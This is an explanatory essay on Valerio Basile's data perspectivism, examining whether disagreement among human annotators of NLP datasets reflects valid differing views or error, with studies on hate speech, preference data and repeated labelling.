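# Valerio Basile's Data Perspectivism: Is Disagreement Among Annotators Signal or Noise?

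## What does data perspectivism claim about disagreement?

Data perspectivism is the position in artificial intelligence that when people label the same example differently, several of their labels can be valid at once. Perspectivists hold that researchers should keep these labels when they build datasets and models. Programs that sort text or images commonly learn from examples labelled by hand, and the people who label them, called annotators, often disagree. The usual practice is to merge their labels into one and treat the result as the correct answer.

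Valerio Basile is an associate professor at the University of Turin who works on computational models of language. According to his university profile, he wrote the Perspectivist Data Manifesto. His case for data perspectivism grew out of studies of hate speech detection.

### How labels become a gold standard

Suppose a team wants software that flags hate speech on a social network. *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (Basile, 2020) describes the standard procedure. The team needs a set of posts, guidelines that describe hate speech with examples, a list of permitted labels ("hateful" and "not hateful") and a group of annotators. The annotators may be experts or people with relevant experience, such as victims of hate speech, but often they are the researchers' students and friends. Many teams instead hire annotators through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical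 Turk, where labour is cheaper but the team knows less about them, and each annotator sees only part of the data.

Five annotators read a post that makes a joke about immigrants, and all of them understand the joke. Three call it hateful, and two call it crude but not hateful. Under a majority vote, the post goes into the dataset as "hateful", just like a post on which all five agreed. The finished dataset, with one label per post, is called the gold standard. Researchers train a classifier on one part of it and test the classifier on another. If the classifier labels this post "not hateful", they count an error, even though two of the five annotators gave the same answer. Before taking the majority vote, some teams try to settle such disagreements by discussing them, rereading the guidelines or asking an extra annotator, which is called harmonisation.

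Before merging the labels, the team usually measures inter-annotator agreement. The simplest measure is the percentage of posts on which everyone chose the same label. This overstates agreement when one label is rare, because two people who mark nearly everything "not hateful" will match most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 100 posts as hateful and agree on 80 posts. The rate expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, much lower than the observed rate of 0.8. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also works when not everyone labelled every post. Researchers take a low score as a sign that the task is hard, and they often use agreement to estimate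 the best performance they can expect from a machine.

### From filtering divisive posts to modelling them

Basile's early work treated disagreement among annotators as a nuisance. In *A New Measure of Polarization in the Annotation of Hate Speech*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2019) measured how much each tweet polarised its annotators. They used three datasets in English and Italian, which included sexist, racist and homophobic tweets and had been labelled by experts and crowd workers. They removed highly polarising tweets, gave more weight to less polarising ones, and found that a classifier trained on the altered data predicted hate speech better. A year later, Basile explained the result by saying that "the high subjectivity of the phenomenon tends to confuse the supervised classifier".

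In the next study, *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) kept the divisive tweets and tried to learn from the disagreement. They split the annotators automatically into groups, aiming to bring together people of similar ethnicity, social background or culture. They then built a separate gold standard for each group and trained a classifier on each one. These classifiers beat a baseline trained on everyone's merged labels. An "inclusive" classifier that combined them did better still, with the clearest gain in recall, the share of actual hate speech that a program catches. This is roughly what one would expect if some group saw hate where the overall majority did not.

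So polarised tweets, previously an obstacle to training, became usable training data. The method still didn't preserve every annotator's view, because it gave each group a single label per tweet, and a lone dissenter's label within a group was still lost. It also formed the groups from patterns of labelling, so they may not match any real community. A better score shows only that the minority labels carried information a classifier could use, not whether those labels were right.

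### Three propositions

In the 2020 paper, Basile calls a task subjective when the judgement depends on factors in the person judging, and objective when it depends only on the thing judged. Part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on, is near the objective end of this scale. Annotators still tag some words inconsistently, but Basile attributes this mostly to "a different interpretation of the rules, or genuine mistakes". Judging whether language is offensive is near the subjective end, because different expressions offend different people. In such cases, he argues, "all the opinions of the annotators are correct".

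The first of Basile's three propositions is that when annotators disagree because their opinions differ, researchers should give all of their labels equal consideration as they build the gold standard. This covers the two annotators who understood the joke and did not find it hateful, but not someone who missed the punchline, skipped a paragraph of the guidelines or pressed the wrong key. Basile therefore does not have to treat every stray label as a viewpoint, but he leaves researchers with a practical problem, because a mistake and an opinion look the same in a spreadsheet of labels.

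The second proposition is that "manually annotated language resources should always be published along with all their single annotations." It isn't limited to matters of opinion, so it applies to part-of-speech tags as much as to hate speech. Basile's reason comes partly from experience, since neither of the studies with Akhtar and Patti would have been possible with merged labels alone.

The third is about testing: "Predictive models for highly subjective phenomena should be tested against pre-aggregated benchmarks." Here "pre-aggregated" refers to the annotators' labels before they are merged, which other researchers call disaggregated labels. A test that accepts only one answer per post gives a model little credit for representing several viewpoints. Basile did not say which measure should replace the usual score, but offered a simulation with artificial annotators as one possible approach.

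Basile also criticizes kappa and related agreement measures because a low score on a subjective task mixes the task's difficulty with real differences of opinion, and a single number cannot separate them.

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, objects to the claim that all the opinions are correct, arguing that perspectivists confuse truth with sincerity. An annotator who finds a post offensive may be reporting honestly, but on this view the report is evidence about the annotator, not the text. Basile's definition partly answers the objection, since he defines a subjective task as one where the judgement depends on the judge. The objection seems stronger where the label is meant to describe the post itself, for instance when a moderator must decide whether it breaks a written rule.

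### Weak and strong perspectivism

The claim soon grew beyond language. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) proposed "data perspectivism" even for tasks that most people regard as objective, especially medical diagnosis. They cited a study in which agreement on grading ovarian cancer slides reached a kappa of only 0.25. In 2023 Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a revised version under the same title at AAAI, a large AI conference, and added a radiology example. Thirteen radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none of them matched the majority in more than 89% of cases. They conclude that a majority label can poorly represent everyone involved. But the same figure would arise if each radiologist made occasional mistakes that the vote corrected, so it does not by itself show that the dissenting diagnoses were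 valid.

Both versions distinguish two forms of the position. Weak perspectivism means collecting many labels per item, even if researchers later reduce them to one. It includes meetings where experts discuss their views before agreeing on a single answer. Researchers might do this because they distrust individual annotators or because they accept that people can differ without being wrong. Strong perspectivism means keeping the separate labels through training, testing or both. For the joke that split annotators three to two, weak perspectivism lets researchers reduce the five votes to one label, while strong perspectivism keeps all five. Basile and colleagues use this distinction to classify existing methods.

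| Method | Form | What happens to the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority | Weak | At least 12 people label it; researchers discard it unless a statistically significant majority emerges |
| Weighted majority | Weak | More reliable annotators count for more, and one label survives |
| Consensus labelling | Weak | The annotators work towards one agreed label |
| Multi-task learning | Strong | One model learns to predict the majority label and each person's own label |
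| Ensemble | Strong | Several models learn from different samples of the labels, and researchers combine them |
| Soft-loss learning | Strong | The model learns from the whole distribution: 60% "hateful", 40% "not hateful" |

Under this classification, the 2019 study is weak perspectivism and the 2020 study is strong, but the boundary is not always clear. The authors say the easiest way to be a strong perspectivist is to copy an item once per label, so that the joke would appear three times as "hateful" and twice as "not hateful". Yet their own list of methods classes this copying as weak. Later writers draw the line slightly differently. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), for example, the strong form requires several perspectives in the model's output as well as in the annotation. Anyone who claims that "perspectivism works" therefore needs to specify which procedure they mean.

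The 2021 preprint introduces an "intersubjectivity spectrum" to help researchers choose between the two forms. Its authors dislike the plain opposition of subjective and objective, partly because people take "subjective" to mean "unreliable". They treat total subjectivity and total objectivity as ideal extremes that no real judgement reaches. People who label a post share a language and a culture, so their reactions are never wholly private, and even a sensor takes its reading under particular conditions. Annotators seldom disagree on tasks near the objective end, where intersubjectivity is high, and disagree more as it falls. Locating a task on the spectrum is meant to show whether keeping several labels preserves individual insight or makes the data less reliable.

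Conceding that last possibility makes the position more moderate than its slogans. But the spectrum is of limited help because Basile and colleagues tie it to agreement scores, and they list the annotators' experience, commitment and competence among the reasons for low agreement, along with the ambiguity of the material. A task could land at the low end because opinions differ or because the annotators lack training, and these call for different remedies. The AAAI version omits the discussion of the spectrum, though it keeps the term "low-intersubjectivity tasks" and allows that some divergent labels in them may come from error, inattention or negligence. Both versions also concede that the approach costs more and complicates evaluation.

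### The manifesto, the workshops and the survey

The Perspectivist Data Manifesto is a short online document that the 2021 preprint cites. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey Basile co-wrote, lists the manifesto's three requests: that researchers not publish annotated language resources with only aggregated labels, that they promote perspectivist methods to colleagues and in footnotes to their papers, and that they send in links to relevant literature and to public datasets with disaggregated labels.

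The argument around these requests is more heated. In a sentence that Valette quotes, the manifesto says that aggregation and harmonisation "destroy any personal opinion, nuance, and rich linguistic knowledge" that annotators owe to their different backgrounds. This is literally true only when a team discards the separate labels. A dataset that lists the majority label alongside all five original labels has lost nothing, and it satisfies the first request. Basile has sometimes put the idea more absolutely. *Modeling and Evaluation for Perspectivist NLP* (Basile, 2024), a talk abstract, describes a line of research that proposes "to never aggregate human annotations", which would seem to exclude weak perspectivism altogether. The demand to keep and release the separate labels is narrower and much easier to defend.

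The NLPerspectives workshop series has built on the manifesto since 2022, and one of its goals is a shared repository of disaggregated datasets. Basile helped organise the first workshop, held that June alongside LREC, a conference on language resources. The series has met every year since, and the fifth workshop took place on 12 May 2026 in Palma de Mallorca, again with LREC. Its programme included Basile's paper "A Measure of Systematic Disagreement" and a look back by Gavin Abercrombie, who co-organised the first workshop, at what "truth" means in the field after five editions.

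The survey drew heavily on the same community. Frenda and colleagues collected 40 publications from about six months of responses to the manifesto's call in 2022, the 15 papers of the first workshop, and two public competitions on learning from disagreement. They included 37 of these in the survey. Most of the work concerns subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language or recognising emotions, but a few papers cover supposedly objective tasks such as deciding which sense of a word a writer intended. Because of how the papers were gathered, the collection is a good guide to what perspectivists do but a poor basis for judging how often their methods beat the alternatives.

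The idea has also broadened since 2020. Basile's first proposition covered only diverging opinions. The survey says labels may differ because of noise, such as inattention or poor task design, or because of valid disagreement, which it traces to subjectivity, ambiguity or the difficulty of the task. Valid disagreement therefore also includes posts with two possible readings and cases that are simply hard to judge. Many researchers now call such differences "human label variation". According to *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Barbara Plank adopted this term in 2022 because "disagreement" can suggest that somebody must be wrong.

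## How much disagreement comes from error, ambiguity or poor guidelines?

Annotators who share the same values can still label a text differently because one of them made an error, such as breaking a rule in the guidelines, because the text has two readings, or because nobody defined the category properly. A critic of perspectivism can therefore accept that people hold different opinions and still ask how many of the conflicting labels in a real dataset reflect those differences. Estimates of the share due to error range from under 1% to 65%.

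### Errors and double meanings

The highest estimate comes from *Disagreement space in argument analysis* (Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed, 2022), a study of 67 short excerpts from *Question Time*, a BBC political debate programme on which politicians and other public figures answer questions from the public. Two trained annotators independently mapped the argument in each excerpt, splitting it into statements and marking which ones support, contradict or rephrase others. A senior analyst then compared the maps and sorted the 1,402 differences by cause.

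Most were errors, meaning that an annotator broke a rule in the manual. For example, some annotators kept phrases such as "I think", which they were supposed to leave out. In another case, a speaker said "It is deep hypocrisy" about letting footballers and VIPs into the country without quarantine during lockdown. One annotator recorded this as a claim that the politician Robert Buckland was hypocritical, which the context did not support.

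Other differences came from the language itself. Discussing Covid-19, the politician Andy Burnham said that cases were high but were not translating into hospital admissions, and finished with "So creeping up." One annotator took this to mean that deaths were creeping up, and the other that cases were. The analyst accepted both readings and counted the difference as ambiguity. The analyst separately counted cases of vague wording, where annotators differ over, for example, how much of the previous sentence "that" refers to.

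The disagreement in the Burnham case comes from ambiguity, because Burnham left out a word and the annotators had to guess which. Neither annotator broke a rule, so it isn't an error, and two people who share every political opinion would still have to guess, so it isn't a difference in values. A rough way to tell the three apart is to imagine showing each annotator the other's label. Someone who made a slip will take it back, someone with a different opinion will stand by their label, and someone who met an ambiguous sentence can accept both.

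Basile's first proposition, which concerns diverging opinions, does not strictly cover such cases. Keeping both labels still makes sense, because otherwise a program that finds the other legitimate reading is marked wrong. But the annotators' age or background would probably not explain the split. The software in this study could not record two readings, so annotators had to pick the likelier one. Basile and colleagues recommend letting annotators choose several labels, or "none of these", which could reveal an ambiguity even when only one person labels the text.

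Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, sorted disagreements about offensive language by cause and got nearly the opposite result. They used English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement, each labeled by five crowd workers. A linguist read 2,574 tweets on which the workers had split three to two or four to one, and picked the most likely cause of each split. Only 12 splits looked like the result of carelessness, such as a worker labeling a harmless line about art "offensive".

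| Cause of disagreement | Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, political debate | Sandri and colleagues, offensive tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator error | 907 (65%) | 12 (0.5%) |
| Vague or ambiguous language | 495 (35%) | 503 (20%) |
| Missing context | Not counted separately | 360 (14%) |
| Annotators' opinions or sensitivities | No category | 1,699 (66%) |
| Unclear guidelines | No category | No category |

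The team that built the tweet dataset had used strict quality control to exclude poor workers, so the 0.5% is weak evidence about crowdsourced labels in general. The linguist also had to infer each cause from the text, and treated personal bias as likely whenever a tweet touched a divisive topic. A careless click on a tweet about Black Lives Matter would therefore probably have counted as an opinion. About 40% of the tweets had more than one plausible cause, but the table includes only the first. When a second linguist sorted 200 of the tweets, the two disagreed on some of the causes, with a kappa of 0.59.

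The debate study had no category for disagreements caused by differing values, so any such disagreements had to go under other categories. The 65% is also a share of labelled differences, not of excerpts, and one mistake could count twice. For instance, an annotator who failed to split a sentence in two was also counted as missing the relation between its halves.

I suspect that most of the gap, though, comes from the tasks.

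The debate annotators had taken a 15-hour course on a detailed manual, so they had far more rules to follow than someone deciding whether a tweet is offensive. The share of error depends partly on how much a task's designers have written down, so neither figure transfers to another dataset. Training doesn't prevent all errors, either. Because their annotators were experts, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues had expected the moderate agreement between them to reflect something deeper than simple mistakes.

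Basile and colleagues accept that carelessness explains some divergent labels, but they don't estimate how many. They call for models that can separate subjectivity from error, and for research into when this is possible.

Frenda and colleagues also distinguish between disagreement, subjectivity and reliability, which are easy to confuse. Disagreement is what researchers observe and measure. Subjectivity is a property of the phenomenon, and is the extent to which an annotator's own perception influences the label. Reliability is a property of the annotators and their labels. Unreliable annotators can raise disagreement even when a task involves little subjectivity.

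This is a fair answer to the charge that perspectivists mistake every stray label for a viewpoint. But it has no obvious place for "So creeping up", where reliable annotators disagreed about something unrelated to their feelings, although the survey's glossary lists ambiguity as a source of valid disagreement. When Frenda and colleagues describe the *Question Time* study, they name its three categories but don't mention that errors made up 65% of the total, which is the result a sceptic would most want to know.

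### When nobody defined the category

The last row of the table is empty because neither team counted unclear guidelines as a cause. Sandri and colleagues mention vague annotation schemes among the causes earlier researchers listed, but their own taxonomy has no category for them. Some disagreements caused by unclear guidelines were probably counted in other categories.

Sandri and colleagues put casual swearing, as in the tweet "2nd wave about to be a bitch", under subjectivity because some people find such words hurtful and others barely notice them. In their test data, swearing accounted for 427 of the 1,197 tweets they attributed to subjectivity. But if the guidelines stated whether casual swearing counts as offensive, annotators with quite different feelings about the word could agree on the label. Without such a rule, two people with the same reaction might disagree because one takes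 "offensive" to mean "rude" and the other takes it to mean "hurtful to somebody".

Whether adding the rule would improve the dataset depends on what the dataset is for. Röttger and colleagues distinguished two approaches in a 2022 paper, which Frenda and colleagues summarise. Designers who want everyone to apply one policy use prescriptive annotation, which discourages subjectivity, while those who want to record what different people believe use descriptive annotation, which encourages it. Röttger and colleagues do not rank one above the other.

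A social network that bans slurs but allows casual swearing needs prescriptive labels. If its annotators disagree about the tweet above, either the policy was unclear or someone misapplied it, and the network can fix the problem by rewriting the rule or retraining the annotator. A researcher who wants to know which jokes about immigrants people find hateful needs descriptive labels. Disagreement is then part of what the researcher is studying, so tightening the guidelines to remove it would defeat the purpose of the study.

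Frenda and colleagues say that perspectivist annotation "clearly falls under the descriptive paradigm". This narrows the position considerably, because perspectivists then have no objection to a moderation team that wants one answer per post. The distinction is less clear in practice, since the survey's own list of perspectivist datasets includes the *Question Time* corpus, whose annotators had to follow a strict manual. Hate speech annotators also usually receive a definition with examples, so one who dissents may have a different opinion or may have misread the definition.

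Separate labels are still useful under a single policy, because designers can look for clusters of split votes to find the rules that need rewriting. This supports Basile's second proposition, that every label should be published, but it does not justify treating every label as equally correct.

### Tired annotators

Valette, who addresses the manifesto directly, adds working conditions to the possible causes, starting from the charge that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. If a label records an annotator's honest reaction, then anything that affects the reaction also affects the label, including whether the annotator is tired, hungry or worried about the future. An annotator might shrug off a crude joke at nine in the morning but mark a similar one as hateful after reading several hundred. The annotator meant both labels, but they don't represent two different points of view.

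Valette compares annotation to Taylorism, factory management that divides work into small, closely controlled tasks. A project manager chooses the texts and writes the guide, a curator trains the annotators and checks their output, and the annotators work through samples without seeing the whole. The work is repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and it can expose people to harmful material for long periods. According to Valette, the manifesto denounces the loss of annotators' opinions but mentions their pay only in a footnote. The variation that perspectivists value may be, in Valette's words, "an effect of arduous working conditions".

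Valette proposes asking better-paid people for fewer, more considered judgements. For example, researchers could identify a habitual hater and collect all of that person's tweets, instead of having annotators label hateful tweets one at a time. They could also use texts that already have labels, such as reviews with ratings.

The argument is plausible, but Valette gives no measurement of how much variation comes from fatigue or low pay. Valette also explicitly sets aside the scientific merits of perspectivism, so the critique does not challenge the finding that separate labels can help a classifier. Valette says perspectivists treat error as a positive value, but Basile's first proposition does not do this. The critique appeared in the proceedings of the 2024 NLPerspectives workshop, which Basile co-edited.

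Basile and colleagues had already addressed part of the problem in their AAAI paper by recommending that researchers report any incentive the annotators received, how long the labelling took and, in critical fields such as medicine and law, the working conditions. With these records and each annotator's labels, others could look for signs of fatigue, which is impossible with majority labels alone. The records would not reduce the tedium of the work, which is Valette's main complaint.

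### Doctors who disagree about a patient

Drawing on a 2015 paper by Aroyo and Welty, Basile and colleagues argue that treating disagreement as noise rests on two mistaken beliefs: that every example has a single correct interpretation, and that disagreement is always bad. They add that much disagreement persists. In one study they cite, raters disagreed more than half the time when identifying Parkinson's disease, and structured group discussion did not fully resolve their disagreement. Discussion should usually correct careless errors, so the disagreement that remained is decent evidence of another cause.

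A persistent split between diagnoses is weaker evidence that the conflicting diagnoses were all valid. The patient either has Parkinson's disease or does not, and the split may only mean that the available signs are inconclusive.

Each of the 13 radiologists departed from the majority on some images, but the majority label can still be a far more accurate guide to the patient's condition than any one radiologist's label. Suppose that 13 doctors answer a yes-or-no question about each image, that each is right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Each doctor will match the majority on only about 80% of the images, yet the majority will be right on more than 99% of them.

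Doctors' mistakes are not independent, because an image that is difficult for one doctor is difficult for others too. Basile and colleagues similarly warn that some cases are so complex that most raters get them wrong and the real experts are a minority. This is a good objection to simple majority voting, but it assumes that these cases have a right answer, so it can't also be used to argue that every rater is correct.

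Basile and colleagues seem to accept that some answers are better than others even when agreement is low. After citing the low agreement on ovarian cancer slides, they suggest weighting the individual judgements to identify the most reliable ones. Elsewhere they recommend recruiting enough raters to form a majority "of superhuman accuracy", a phrase that makes little sense if all answers are equally good. Low agreement of this kind is a strong reason to collect more opinions, as weak perspectivism recommends, but it does not make those opinions equally correct.

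However, some medical labels, such as a tumour's grade, are categories that pathologists have defined rather than plain facts about the patient. Some of the disagreement about ovarian cancer may therefore come from unclear borders between grades. Basile and colleagues note that when people train a self-driving car, several actions may be reasonable in the same situation, and the same is presumably true of some treatments. The case for keeping several answers looks stronger for such choices than for diagnosis.

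### The 25% figure

There is a more reassuring estimate of error for the data that developers use to train chatbots. Annotators say which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce the kind of response people chose. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, report that over 30% of the examples in two such datasets contain disagreement, and that fewer than 25% of those cases should count as pure annotation error.

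*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the numbers. The first, the share of response pairs on which annotators diverged, holds up well. The MultiPref dataset has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they restored the most contested examples, which the original release had excluded.

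They read 100 diverging examples from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the authors then sorted 50 more from each to check that they agreed, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. An example could belong to several categories. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear prompts played a part in about a fifth of cases in each dataset.

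The category called "errors" covered 14% and 24%, which appears to be the source of the "fewer than 25%" figure. But it refers to errors in the chatbot's responses, such as invented facts or garbled text. Xu and colleagues define annotation error as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or technical trouble with the interface, which overlaps only partly with that category. Zhang and colleagues group together cases where one annotator overlooks a false statement that another catches, which is a slip, and cases where both notice it but one minds less, which is a difference in priorities.

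The study had no category for careless annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so a random click can easily look like a preference for short answers. The true share of annotator error could be well below or well above 25%.

Zhang and colleagues have other evidence that the disagreement isn't all random. They trained models to predict which pairs would divide people. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, their main methods scored between 0.58 and 0.65, while standard models scored below 0.5. Purely random slips can't be predicted from the text, so something in the prompts or responses must be driving part of the disagreement. But the scores are modest, and a long or confusing response could produce more slips as well as more differences of taste. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask the annotators why they chose as they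 did.

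## Can errors be told apart from differing opinions?

Suppose ten annotators label a post and split six to four. If the post has one right answer, but the task is so hard that each person gets it wrong 40% of the time, the chance that exactly six of them are right is about 0.25. If instead the annotators form two groups of five with opposite opinions, and each person makes a mistake only 10% of the time, the chance of exactly six labels for a given side is about 0.22. A researcher who sees only the split has almost no evidence about which happened.

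Asking everyone to label the post again, once they have forgotten their first answers, is more informative because random mistakes are less likely to recur than opinions. Someone who errs 40% of the time repeats the first label with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which is close to chance. Someone with an opinion who slips 10% of the time repeats it with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But relabeling cannot separate a stable opinion from a consistent misreading of the guidelines. An annotator who mistakenly thinks that only posts with slurs count as hateful will also give the same label twice.

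### Basile's simulation

In 2020 Basile built a larger artificial example to show that standard evaluation doesn't distinguish difficulty from subjectivity. Ten simulated annotators, in two groups of five with different "backgrounds", labelled 1,000 items as 0 or 1. Difficulty was the chance that an annotator gave the wrong label. Subjectivity was the chance that an item's correct label depended on the annotator's group. Basile varied each from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1 and ran every combination ten times. Each item also had 100 yes-or-no features that correlated with the labels, with 20% random noise, so a classifier's expected accuracy was about 80% when difficulty and subjectivity were both zero.

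Basile first merged the labels by majority vote, then trained and tested a small neural network on the result. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but the link weakened as subjectivity increased. A low score on a highly subjective task is therefore poor evidence that the annotators found the items hard. Basile then trained and tested a separate classifier on each of the ten annotators' labels and averaged the accuracies. This average tracked difficulty much more closely than the majority-vote accuracy did.

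This is probably because a classifier can learn a consistent opinion from one person's labels, whereas random mistakes follow no pattern and only lower the score. The setup was also unusually hard for majority voting. With two equal groups, a subjective item would split five to five unless somebody made a mistake, so either a mistake or a tie-break would decide the merged label.

Basile took the result as evidence that all the annotators' opinions matter for fair evaluation. It supports the narrower claim that separate scores can distinguish difficulty from subjectivity when errors are random and opinions are consistent. Basile knew which labels were errors because the simulation had created them. In a real dataset nobody knows this, and an annotator who always misapplies a rule is as predictable as one with an opinion. The average also describes a whole dataset, so a researcher could not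 use it to decide which of the four dissenting labels to discard.

### Checking the annotators

With real data, the easiest check is to include some control questions, whose answers the researchers already know. This can work even for matters of opinion, because few tasks are entirely subjective. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) defines a question as purely subjective if every option is correct, and partially subjective if more than one option is correct but not all of them. Most questions about offence or emotion are probably partially subjective, so annotators can still get them wrong.

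In *Objective Assessment of Subjective Tasks in Crowdsourcing Applications* (2020), Haralabopoulos, Tsikandilakis and colleagues asked crowd workers which of eight emotions best described each of 456 words, chosen because people associate them with varied emotions. They mixed in control words that name an emotion outright, such as "joyful" and "angered", and discarded all the labels of anyone who got a control word wrong. Filtering by agreement with the majority would penalise an attentive worker with unusual feelings about the other words, but this check would keep all of that worker's labels.

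The benefit was small and uneven. Haralabopoulos and colleagues compared the results with an established list of words and their emotions. Filtering raised the average correlation with this list from 0.58 to 0.62 when half the words were control words, and from 0.56 to 0.58 when a quarter were, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.57 when a third were. The list also records other people's judgements, so a closer match doesn't prove that the labels are better. And since workers got about 99% of the control words right, the test could catch little beyond inattention, and someone who knew what "joyful" means could pass it despite misunderstanding the task.

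Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, used repeated labelling to investigate why annotators disagree. If annotators disagree with one another but each repeats their own label, the item is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or their work is poor. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 high-disagreement items from each of four English datasets, then labelled them all again two weeks later. Overall, they repeated their own label only 74.2% of the time.

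| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier label | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Entailment (does one sentence follow from another?) | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Anaphora (does a word such as "it" refer to something?) | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |

The last column is a rough guide to how much people differ, because annotators with the same views and the same rate of random slips would agree with one another as often as they agree with themselves. On offensive language, which perspectivists care about most, lasting differences between people added only about six points of disagreement. They added more than twice as much on entailment, which many researchers regard as objective. The study used 16 people and deliberately contested items, so this ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, the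 results suggest that some apparent clashes of opinion arise because people haven't made up their minds.

An annotator can change a label without having made a mistake, though. Someone faced with Burnham's "So creeping up" could reasonably choose one reading today and the other two weeks later. Even the person who invented a set of categories may apply them differently the next time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and label each episode on three occasions, five weeks to ten months apart. The expert had designed the seven labels, yet the kappas between rounds were only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the same labels tended to reappear one step earlier or later, so the changes were not random. The study had only one reader, but unfamiliarity with the categories cannot explain the result.

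Abercrombie and colleagues also tested directly whether consistency separates subjective items from ambiguous ones. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The final categories had no significant relationship to how consistently the crowd workers had labelled the items, and Abercrombie and colleagues concluded that they had failed to validate their theory. However, the two researchers had agreed poorly before the discussion, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. The theory may be wrong, or their sorting may have been too unreliable to test it.

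Few existing datasets allow even this check. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

### Asking for reasons

A more direct way to find errors is to ask annotators to reconsider. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first made the second true, false or neither. The annotators wrote a one-sentence reason for each label they chose. At least a month later, they read everyone's reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

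In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because a minimum price doesn't determine the maximum, and they later stood by this. Another chose "false" because the text mentioned cents and not dollars, but later rejected that reason, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label still counted as an error, because the test was whether the annotator who chose a label later stood by it.

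By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, or about 15%. (Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report errors in 188 of the 500 items, which must rest on a looser count, because 129 labels can belong to at most 129 items.) Without the errors, the average item still had 1.5 labels, down from 1.76. Much of the disagreement therefore remained after a serious attempt to remove mistakes, which is probably the best evidence here for the perspectivist view. The sentence pairs came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the 15% does not apply to ordinary data.

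Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested methods for finding these errors. Each method ranked the labels from most to least suspicious, and the researchers counted the errors among the top 100. A random 100 labels would include about 15 errors. Standard error-detection programs found 18 to 24, and GPT-4, which could also read the reasons, found 46. Today's models would probably find more. The best method based on human judgements, which counted how many of the other annotators' verdicts supported a label, found 47.

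Another ranking started with the labels that the fewest of 100 earlier crowd workers had chosen, and 35 of its top 100 labels were errors. Unpopular labels were therefore more likely than average to be errors, but most of the top 100 were still defended by at least one annotator who had chosen them. Deleting these labels as noise would have removed more defensible answers than errors.

The method depends on annotators being good judges of their own work. An annotator can stand by a misreading, or drop a reasonable answer after seeing a more persuasive one. The method is also slow, since each annotator spent about 41 hours on 500 items.

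Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to estimate where the variation came from. Their framework, adapted from a model used in psychology and survey research, treats a label as the result of five things: a meaning that everyone shares, the annotator's own lasting interpretation of the item, the item's difficulty, the annotator's general habits, and passing lapses such as tiredness. If the same people label many of the same items more than once, researchers can estimate how much each source contributes.

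Chew and colleagues found that the main source of errors depended on how they defined an error. When they counted every departure from the consensus, differences between items mattered more than differences between annotators. When they counted only labels that the annotators who gave them later rejected, nearly all the variation they could attribute came from differences between annotators. The odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, partly because Chew and colleagues used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous. Yet the odds that annotators would reject their own labels on these items were about a third lower, so those who departed from the consensus there tended to stand by their answers.

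Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit several individual truths better than one shared truth, partly because certain annotators tended to accept certain others' reasons. But these pairings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation that their model attributed to a source. Differences between items accounted for about 40%, and the strictness of the person judging, which doesn't necessarily reflect a different viewpoint, accounted for about half. In four of the 16 pairings, annotators judged their own reasons, which people may simply favour. Chew and colleagues also warn that two annotators might agree because they share a bad shortcut, such as trusting sentences with many words in common. They say the method gives "evidence toward, not a proof of, human label variation".

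### Sorting annotators into groups

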